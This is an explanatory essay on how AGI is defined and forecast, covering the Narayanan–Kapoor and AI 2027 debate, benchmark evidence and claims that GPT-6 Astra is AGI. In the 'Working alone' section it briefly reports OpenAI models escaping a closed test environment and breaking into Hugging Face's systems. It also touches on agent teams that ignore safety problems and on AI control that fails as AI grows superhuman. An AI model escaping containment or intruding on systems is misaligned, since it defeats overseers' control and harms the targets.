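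Gallie thought words like "art" and "democracy" work this way. Such a word credits someone with a valuable achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and it can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie held that no argument can settle these disputes, even though both sides have perfectly respectable arguments.

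"AGI" fits most of this description. Calling a system AGI is usually a compliment, and a valuable one for the company that made it. People rank breadth, learning, independence and physical skill differently, and they have changed their standards as AI has improved. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI and predicts that evidence about what AI can do won't end the argument by itself. In 2023, for example, researchers said they saw "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

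Gallie considered the objection that the fast bowlers and the accurate bowlers may be trying to do different things. He answered that they are competing for the same title if they all learned the game by imitating the same model, such as a famous early team, and all accept that it showed how to play. *Definitional alignment* leaves open whether AGI has a shared model like this. The human mind is the natural candidate, and it suits definitions that compare AI with people, but not those based on profits or economic growth, which seem to be separate ideas that share a name.

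Forecasters can work around unclear AGI terms. Even if they never agree about which systems count as AGI, they can still agree about how well each system performs specific tasks.

### What the six writers agreed on

The joint essay defines the disputed term instead of banning it, which serves much the same purpose. Using that definition, both sides then agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI.

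"Normal" is also a word worth banning here. In a forum discussion titled *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one participant said that it suggested smartphones, apps and autocorrect, whereas Narayanan seemed to imagine a gradual route to AI that could run a whole company without human help. The Asterisk essay makes more specific predictions. It predicts that until strong AGI exists, industries will hand work to AI slowly, as they become convinced that it is reliable and build what they need to use it. It also predicts that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because the other parts will hold it back. For example, if coding takes up 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 60 per cent as long as before.

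They also agreed that things would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

All six thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every capability test mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, possibly even tests with "AGI" in their names.

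Finally, they agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that in early 2029 people would still be doing most jobs and AI would not be discovering new science on its own. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", and may no longer agree, since at least one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now thinks TED-AI is more likely than not to arrive before 2028.

Much of the rest of the essay is about policy, where the two sides could agree without sharing a forecast. Both sides wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it might not behave as its makers intend. They opposed giving current AI independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They still disagreed about what will keep very capable AI safe. The *AI 2027* side thinks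 solving the alignment problem itself is extremely important for strong AGI, because other ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls.

### What they still disagreed about

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* side's median dates for strong AGI were all in the 2030s. Unless "many jobs" means only a few per cent of all jobs, the two sides' forecasts were about 40 years apart on the same definition.

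Part of the reason is that they disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't come out of a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. They think it needs a long cycle of use and correction in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. *AI 2027* presents current developments as early signs of strong AGI. To test this, a company could train a system entirely on its own premises and then put it into a hundred unfamiliar workplaces. If the system soon did as well as the best new employees, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong.

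One reader of the essay objected that even if AI needs a lot of feedback, the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of people using the web. This objection is convincing for tasks like booking travel, where a system can get feedback within minutes, but less so for work such as drug development, where results may take years.

The two sides also disagree about how well benchmarks predict real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing benchmarks often don't measure what they are supposed to. An AI that fixes bugs better than people on SWE-Bench may still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* side accepts that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

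This disagreement is about a quantity we can measure. If an AI scores 95 per cent on a benchmark, one side might expect it to finish 85 per cent of similar jobs in a real company without help, and the other might expect 40 per cent. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the current gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work, but it does show that people's impressions are a poor way to measure that gap.

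Narayanan and Kapoor propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also recommends "open-world evaluations", in which an AI attempts one long task in the real world while the experimenter describes what it does. A single attempt can reveal problems that a benchmark misses, but it can't show how often they happen.

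They also disagree about how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research. *AI 2027* forecasts an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes better AI and progress speeds up dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit the speedup.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the question of whether AI will soon improve itself largely fails step 4 of the test. They think that better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the AI, so they would still expect slow effects even if they came to believe that AI will soon improve itself. They complain that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and replied to them at length, treats self-improving AI as central to the dispute, whereas they barely mention it. The question doesn't fail completely, because they admit that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does improve itself.

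Narayanan and Kapoor had another argument with Alexander that turned out to be partly about the meaning of words. They predicted that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. But they were using human ability to mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, whereas Alexander was writing about biological limits. They read his reply several times and still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him.

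It helps to avoid the term "human ability" and ask whether the best AI will clearly beat a team of trained forecasters who have polling data and simple software. If Alexander says yes and the other side says no, they have found the factual part of their dispute, and someone can test it by holding the contest.

When the *AI 2027* side asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a detailed scenario because they think the answer depends on choices people haven't made yet. That is a reasonable position, but it limits this test, which works only on expectations that people are willing to state.

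### Does AGI depend on its environment?

In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that any notion of AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment". If they are right, strong AGI might not arrive when a company first builds a system with the necessary abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor published the fullest version of the argument in May 2025 in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They begin with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on whether AI outperforms humans at most work. That depends partly on what organisations allow AI to do and how they reorganise to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call it a "category error" to judge whether a system outperforms people at their jobs by testing it alone in a laboratory. A medical researcher, for example, may run large experiments on people. Society won't let AI do this by itself, so AI can't do the medical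 researcher's job, however capable it is. They think virtually every job has obstacles like this one.

They add that we can't find out in a laboratory whether a system could, even in theory, do these jobs, because no simulation is as messy as the real world. We could therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect, after people had used it widely. A few months later they wrote that we might not know even then, partly because the idea of AGI is so imprecise.

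Suppose a company finishes a system in 2029. One country lets employers use it from 2032, and another bans it. By 2035 there is enough evidence to show that the system does almost every job better, faster and more cheaply than the best people, and that it could have done so from the start. If strong AGI is a joint property, it arrived no earlier than 2032, in only one of the two countries, and it would cease to exist if that country banned the system too. If strong AGI is a property of the system, it arrived in 2029, although nobody could be sure of this until 2035. Someone who predicted "strong AGI by 2030" would be wrong on the first view and right on the second, even if everyone agreed about what had happened.

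The best reply is to define strong AGI by what a system *could* do in a stated environment. A surgeon who loses her licence still has the skill to operate, and an AI that the law keeps out of hospitals may still be able to do the work. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI, which allows three months to prepare, uses this approach. The joint essay's own definition also refers to what AI systems "can" do.

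Narayanan and Kapoor already accept most of this reply's premises. In the same AI Snake Oil essay, they distinguish *capability*, "an intrinsic property of an AI system", from *power*, which depends on the environment. Their medical researcher example is about power, because it shows that people would stop an AI from doing the job, not that the AI couldn't do it.

The result still depends on which environment we choose, so forecasters should state the environment when they give a date. For example, a system might pass with three months to prepare and fail with none. We can still date an event that depends on its surroundings. Whether a building is the tallest in the world depends on other buildings, yet we can say on which day it became the tallest. Strong AGI depends on its surroundings in a similar way, because "cheaper" depends on wages and the price of computing, and top humans improve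 when they get better tools.

The reply doesn't explain how we would find out that strong AGI had arrived. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that laboratory tests can establish the broad abilities that matter most. Rare mistakes are especially hard to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 jobs, we would need to watch it do about 3,000 jobs without one. That is practical for booking flights, but not for projects that take a year. Strong AGI could therefore arrive on a definite date that nobody knows until long afterwards.

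The joint-property claim also doesn't show that strong AGI has to develop slowly. Defining AGI differently wouldn't change whether training a system requires years of feedback from the world.

### Agreement about an "if"

Fixing the definition cleared up one misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the world to absorb even "humans in the cloud" as gradually as it absorbed the internet, at least if strong AGI comes soon. Before the joint essay, readers could easily have thought they did. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came by a slower route.

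But two forecasters can easily agree about what would happen *if* companies developed strong AGI within a decade when one of them is fairly sure that they won't. Suppose that Carol gives this a 60 per cent chance and Dan gives it 2 per cent, and both are 95 per cent sure that it would make the world abnormal. Their agreement about the effect doesn't bring their forecasts any closer, because Carol's probability that strong AGI will be developed within a decade and make the world abnormal is 57 per cent, and Dan's is about 2 per cent.

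The two sides may not fully agree about the "if" part either. The *AI 2027* side can take "strong AGI" to mean a system in a laboratory with certain abilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor take it to mean a system together with a world that is ready to use it, then both sides accept the same sentence but partly mean different things by it, which Chalmers calls merely verbal agreement.

We can check by asking them a question that doesn't use the term. Suppose that in 2030 a company finishes a system that could do almost any remote job better, faster and more cheaply than the best people. Will most office workers have lost their jobs by 2035? Kokotajlo might well say yes, but Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say no, because they expect deployment to take decades. The sentence in the joint essay covers strong AGI that companies have developed *and deployed*. So the two sides agree about a world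 in which the step that Narayanan and Kapoor consider slowest has already happened quickly.

### Disagreement that survives a shared definition

The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates for strong AGI ranging from 2030 to 2035 in the joint essay. They work closely together and were using the same definition, so the gap is unlikely to come from different meanings of the term.

Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that unclear definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI across the field. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues base this judgement on other people's research, and they don't estimate how much of the disagreement is verbal. Language models mostly drafted their report, and the researchers checked it.

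Forecasts of more clearly defined events provide better evidence of disagreement about the facts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which asked about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. What counts as solving one of these famous mathematics problems is much clearer than what counts as AGI. Yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Some experts may have been confused about how much human help was allowed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

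More discussion doesn't always help. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts in relevant fields spent months in structured discussion about risks to humanity, but they still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI.

A more recent example is *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate of 27 November 2026 published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In it, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. About two weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had given TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

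Given these numbers, Erdil could still share the project's forecast for TED-AI, because full automation may include physical work, and AI could match the top experts without an intelligence explosion. But he would then have to expect something like a dozen years between TED-AI and full automation. The *AI 2027* side, which expects an intelligence explosion, would probably expect a much shorter gap. So the two seem to disagree either about when TED-AI will arrive or about what will happen afterwards, and both are questions of fact.

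Disagreements like these can last because the same evidence fits both sides. Researchers who tracked jobs in Denmark found that AI had hardly any effect on the wider economy up to early 2024. That might suggest AI will spread slowly, but Sarma and colleagues point out that we would also expect little effect at this stage if AI later transforms the economy as electricity did. They expect other evidence to be more useful, such as how much AI research AI is doing and whether the most expensive new models can handle kinds of problems that are new to them.

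### When the definition changes the advice

Some disputes about words matter even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Chalmers gives the example of laws and contracts, where a word's meaning can decide what someone has to do. OpenAI's promise to help a competitor that is close to building AGI is similar, because what it requires depends on what counts as AGI.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the RAND national security exercise in which advice varied with the definition of AGI. Participants had to advise the US president, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then they heard that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold, which it claimed was AGI, and wanted the government's support.

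The definition mattered because it affected how much time the participants thought the government had. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

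The test would have worked well on the company's claim. An adviser could have asked whether the system could break into a defended computer network by itself, or how many researchers' work it could do by the end of the year, instead of debating whether it was AGI. The participants did recognize that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to do so quickly.

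The exercises don't show how much the definition itself affected the participants' advice. Girven, who wrote about the series for RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. But only six of the sessions that Predd and colleagues describe used this scenario, and the participants brought their own definitions. Someone who already feared China might have been more likely to think of AGI as a decisive weapon, and that fear would then explain both the definition and the advice. The organisers could test this by assigning definitions at random and checking whether the advice still differed.

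## How to judge a claim that AGI has arrived

A claim that AGI has already arrived ought to be easier to check than a forecast, because it is about a system that people can try. Four steps are usually enough:

1. Find the definition behind the claim.
2. List everything the definition requires.
3. For each requirement, look for evidence about that particular system.
4. Say which requirements nobody has tested.

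People often skip the last step. When an ability hasn't been tested, enthusiasts tend to assume that the system has it, and critics tend to assume that it doesn't.

The choice of definition alone can decide whether a claim passes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under several kinds of definition, the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on levels of ability, psychological tests or efficient learning. The result was undecided under economic definitions because there wasn't enough evidence about whether AI could replace workers. One person did all the scoring, so others might score some of these differently. The paper also recommends asking who wrote the definition, who profits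 from a "yes", and who is allowed to check.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and "most" work

In the last days of 2025, many technology commentators on X decided that AGI had arrived. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) traces this to updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which could now finish complex tasks far more reliably and with much less supervision. The commentators saw this as progress in a general system that could do almost any work on a computer.

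Around the same time, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. This is a good claim to check because it names both a system and a definition. To meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, Opus 4.5 had to be highly autonomous and outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Ajeya Cotra replied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Opus 4.5 didn't qualify, and gave the example that it couldn't yet manage a profitable vending machine. That shows the system can't do everything, but an AI could fail with vending machines and still outperform people at most work. Cotra gives a better argument in a footnote. AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and Cotra thinks this is why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts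 at one-off tasks. Most well-paid work involves such projects.

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reached the same conclusion about the models of early 2026. He interpreted OpenAI's definition as requiring that employers would prefer an AI for "almost any job", which is also stricter than "most". But Ball's claim is weak even if "most" is enough. The excitement was about programming, and showing that AI outperforms people at most work would require testing it on a broad sample of jobs.

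### The argument in *Nature*

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that large language models already have general intelligence. They used a common definition of it, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They didn't require an AI to be perfect or to have mastered every field, because no human meets either standard. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, they then looked at three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third.

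Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, objected that Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI seemed to change. Daniel Story pointed out that they defined AGI by what humans can do but called it "an anthropocentric bias" to require a body, although controlling a body is one of the things humans do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He argued that a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test, and that nobody would call the table intelligent.

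Maudlin's objection may be right about intelligence, but it doesn't affect strong AGI, which is a standard of performance. Two of Chen and colleagues' replies to critics matter more here. They compare a language model with the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered when asked, and they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. Both replies are reasonable if the question is whether a system is intelligent. But an oracle that waits for questions can't work autonomously, and a system that takes ten times as long to learn doesn't learn as well as top humans. So someone could accept the whole *Nature* argument and still deny, without contradiction, that strong AGI exists.

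Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks are easy to game and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In their most useful example, an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, the models often agreed with the human evaluators' final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to answer confidently. This difference would matter even to an employer who doesn't care what goes on inside the model.

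### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said about the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is partly a prediction about how people will use the term, and it could come true just because they get used to calling these models AGI.

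Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had also said so in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang answered that this had already happened, adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). By that standard, a company would count even if it was worth $1 billion only briefly. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post didn't mention this test.

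The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman was using one of OpenAI's own definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society says that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, and nothing in Brockman's quoted remarks suggests otherwise. Their claims therefore fail at the first step. They might be true, but nobody can check them without guessing what each man means by AGI.

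Both men also had an interest in the answer. Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. For a while, declaring AGI would also have had legal consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, and an expert panel had to confirm any announcement. (Brockman's interviewer thought that the term had since been dropped from the agreement.) These interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a good reason to want independent evidence. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and also that it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age.

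### Testing Astra against other people's definitions

Since Huang and Brockman hadn't offered a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from how they designed it. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

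One of the tests is a list of ten very different tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They would treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system is general. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but one of the tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult can do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* similarly objects that several of the tasks seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Another task, mastering a new video game within hours, is much closer to what a well-educated adult can do.

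The most impressive evidence for Astra is its two scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with another version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what the model can remember. With the standard software, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With the other version, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations instead of losing them.

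The two well-known scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9 per cent, Astra scored 54.8 per cent on the standard software, so memory matters more than the usual comparison suggests.

The lower score, from the standard software, is better for comparing models because that software treats every company's model alike. But an employer would use whatever software worked best, so the 99.9 per cent score is better evidence of what Astra can do in practice. The lower score is still worrying for anyone who hopes a model can learn a job from notes alone. A model that leaves important things out of its notes during a short game may leave out much more over six months.

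ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only a specific part of intelligence. He added that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

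### A score out of 100

Another way to judge a claim is to measure how close a system is to AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They use a psychological theory of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to divide cognition into ten domains:

- general knowledge
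- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests designed for people to measure each domain. Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total, and 100 per cent represents the human level. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but the researchers found critical weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories.

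Their website doesn't give a score for Astra or any other model from 2026. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5 with suitable software, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 per cent in every domain. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A straight line through those two scores would reach 100 per cent in early 2029, but two scores are very little evidence for a trend, and the remaining marks may be harder to get than the ones models already have.

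The main problem with the total is that high scores in some domains can hide low scores in others. A system that gets full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories scores 90 per cent overall, the same as a system that gets 90 per cent in every domain. Yet the first would forget every client it met, while the second might be only slightly disappointing in almost any job.

The lowest domain score would be a poor substitute for the total. It would give the first system zero and the second 90 per cent, but it would also give zero to a deaf person, because of auditory processing, and deaf people don't lack general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on the work and on whether there is a way around it. The ten separate scores are therefore much more informative than the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues report both. They weight the domains equally to reward breadth, but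 an employer who needed a researcher would probably give reasoning more weight than hearing.

Even a score of 100 per cent wouldn't establish strong AGI. The score compares the system with a well-educated adult rather than top humans, and a good score doesn't show that the system can do a job by itself at a reasonable price. Todd also thinks that some missing abilities would be hard to benchmark.

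### Current systems and strong AGI

The evidence is much better for some parts of the definition of strong AGI than for others.

**Learning on the job.** Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in the model itself or in written notes, as long as it can learn and adapt, and that notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. But none of Astra's benchmark results cover months of work in one job, so they can't show whether it keeps up with a top human who started on the same day. In early 2026, Todd thought that models couldn't learn from experience beyond roughly a week's worth of material. His estimate may be out of date, but Astra's ability to meet this requirement is at best untested.

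Astra has made its clearest progress in **unfamiliar settings**. On 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3's levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. Brockman also said that some of the detailed instructions OpenAI wrote for its earlier models made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods by itself. But the people ARC Prize tested were about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't choose for their skill at puzzles, so beating their median is a long way from matching top humans. The games also don't show how Astra would cope with an unfamiliar workplace, where the goals are unclear and colleagues change their minds.

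**Working alone.** In METR's results from earlier in 2026, AI completed software tasks of about three hours with 80 per cent success. If that length kept doubling every four months, it would have passed a full working day by December. Software is a favourable case, though. In early 2026 Todd thought AI was worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Systems can also act independently in ways nobody wants. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. That took considerable autonomy, but not of a kind an employer would want.

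**Coordination.** Two studies from November 2026 found problems when AI agents work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from agents not taking responsibility. In teams, they checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification helped, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people shared resources. The group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody.

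These results mainly show that adding copies of a good agent doesn't automatically produce a good team. They don't show that AI fails the coordination requirement, because both studies compare agents with other arrangements of agents. People in groups also assume that someone else will deal with a problem, and they overuse shared resources. To test the requirement, researchers would have to give the same project to a team of agents and a team of top professionals.

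**Reliability.** Astra probably fails this requirement more clearly than any other. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of using a computer), 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI's own figures as listed by the AGI Society. These tests may be very hard, and without scores for top humans we can't say exactly how far behind Astra is. But it would be surprising if the best people failed more than a quarter of ordinary computer tasks.

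**Speed and cost.** Speed is much less of a problem. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but did it faster. Cost varies a lot between tasks. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in a run that cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed, so the same money would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains. AI was therefore much more expensive than ordinary people on this task. Many everyday tasks, such as summarising a report, are cheap for AI, but strong AGI has to be cheaper than people at nearly all tasks.

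On this evidence, Astra isn't strong AGI. The companies may have better unreleased systems, but a claim about those would need its own evidence.

### Famous theorems and music playlists

Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The problem concerns the equations for how fluids flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society described it on 10 September. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued that AI's mathematical successes didn't show much, because some of the problems it had solved might have stayed open only because they were obscure. That objection doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, which is well known.

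The same weekend, the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it succeeded, but that he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours."

These stories are about different systems, so combining them to say that AI can solve a Millennium problem but can't move a playlist would break the rule in step 3. OpenAI credits the proposed proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to formalise and verify it. Halperin was using an older model. The AGI Society makes the same point about the proof, that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems can do between them.

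Comparing one model's results on different tests is fairer. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The scores aren't on the same scale, but it is striking that the same system nearly completed the first test and failed most of the second.

Part of the reason is probably that mathematics is easy to check. A system can try a thousand proofs and keep only the one that works, but it can't take back a bad email once it has sent it to a customer. Mathematical problems also come fully stated, whereas the hard part of an office job is often working out what the problem is.

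Mathematical results are weaker evidence for strong AGI than their difficulty suggests. Solving a problem that defeated the best mathematicians would show that AI can exceed top humans at one type of task. The definition counts types of task, so proving a famous theorem counts no more than renovating a bathroom. But the theorem would still matter even if AI couldn't renovate a bathroom, because the consequences of AI may depend much more on what it does best.

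### How the 2025 predictions are doing

The joint essay of November 2025 made several predictions that we can begin to check after a year.

Its six writers expected that AI might match or beat experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including tests with "AGI" in their names. That forecast looks right, and perhaps too cautious, since Astra got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Whether AI has beaten experts on *every* test depends on which experts we mean. Astra scored 57.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields. A specialist might beat Astra on the questions from their own field but would surely do much worse on the whole exam.

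They also expected that in early 2029 people would still be doing most jobs and strong AGI would probably not have arrived. Nothing has contradicted either prediction yet, though early 2029 is still two years away. Their example of an AI travel agent that gets distracted and fails to book a flight is harder to judge. OpenAI's launch video showed Astra booking a tennis court. But the six said only that an AI might still fail in 2029, and one success in a company's own demonstration doesn't rule that out.

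The prediction in most trouble is that AI would not be discovering new science on its own by early 2029. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof more than two years before that date. If the proof survives scrutiny, someone who wanted to save the prediction could still dispute two of its words:

- *Science.* Mathematics isn't an experimental science, and a proof doesn't need a laboratory. If the six writers meant discoveries about the natural world, a theorem doesn't count.
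- *On its own.* People presumably chose the problem and decided how much computing power to spend on it. If independence includes choosing what to work on, the model wasn't independent.

Neither defence is very convincing. Most people would call solving a Millennium problem a scientific discovery. And if a student solved a famous problem that a supervisor had suggested, we would still say the student had solved it alone. So if the proof is correct, the prediction has failed for mathematics on the most natural reading, though it may still hold for fields that depend on experiments. The prediction would have been easier to judge if the essay had specified which sciences it covered and how much human help it allowed.

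If the forecast fails in mathematics, that would also affect how we should read the essay's other dates. The six writers expected both independent discovery and strong AGI to still be missing in early 2029. If independent discovery has already arrived in one field while AI still fails several requirements of strong AGI, its arrival is weak evidence that AI will soon meet those requirements.

### If large effects come first

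An AI may need only one or two of the abilities in the definition of strong AGI to have a large effect on the world, even though it needs all of them to qualify as strong AGI. For example, an attacker breaking into a computer network doesn't need a reliable AI, because the AI can fail 99 times and succeed on the next attempt. OpenAI rated Astra its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Axios explains as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a system could cause enormous damage even if it forgot everything at the end of each day and was very bad at renovating bathrooms.

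This matters for the essay's first point of agreement, that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Large effects alone wouldn't refute that claim, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, but sudden effects might. Their argument that organisations adopt technology slowly is strong for hospitals and banks. It is weaker for criminals, who don't have to convince a regulator, and for mathematics, where a proof is useful as soon as someone has checked it. It may also be weak for AI companies. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry's use of its own systems by more than a couple of years once they were capable enough.

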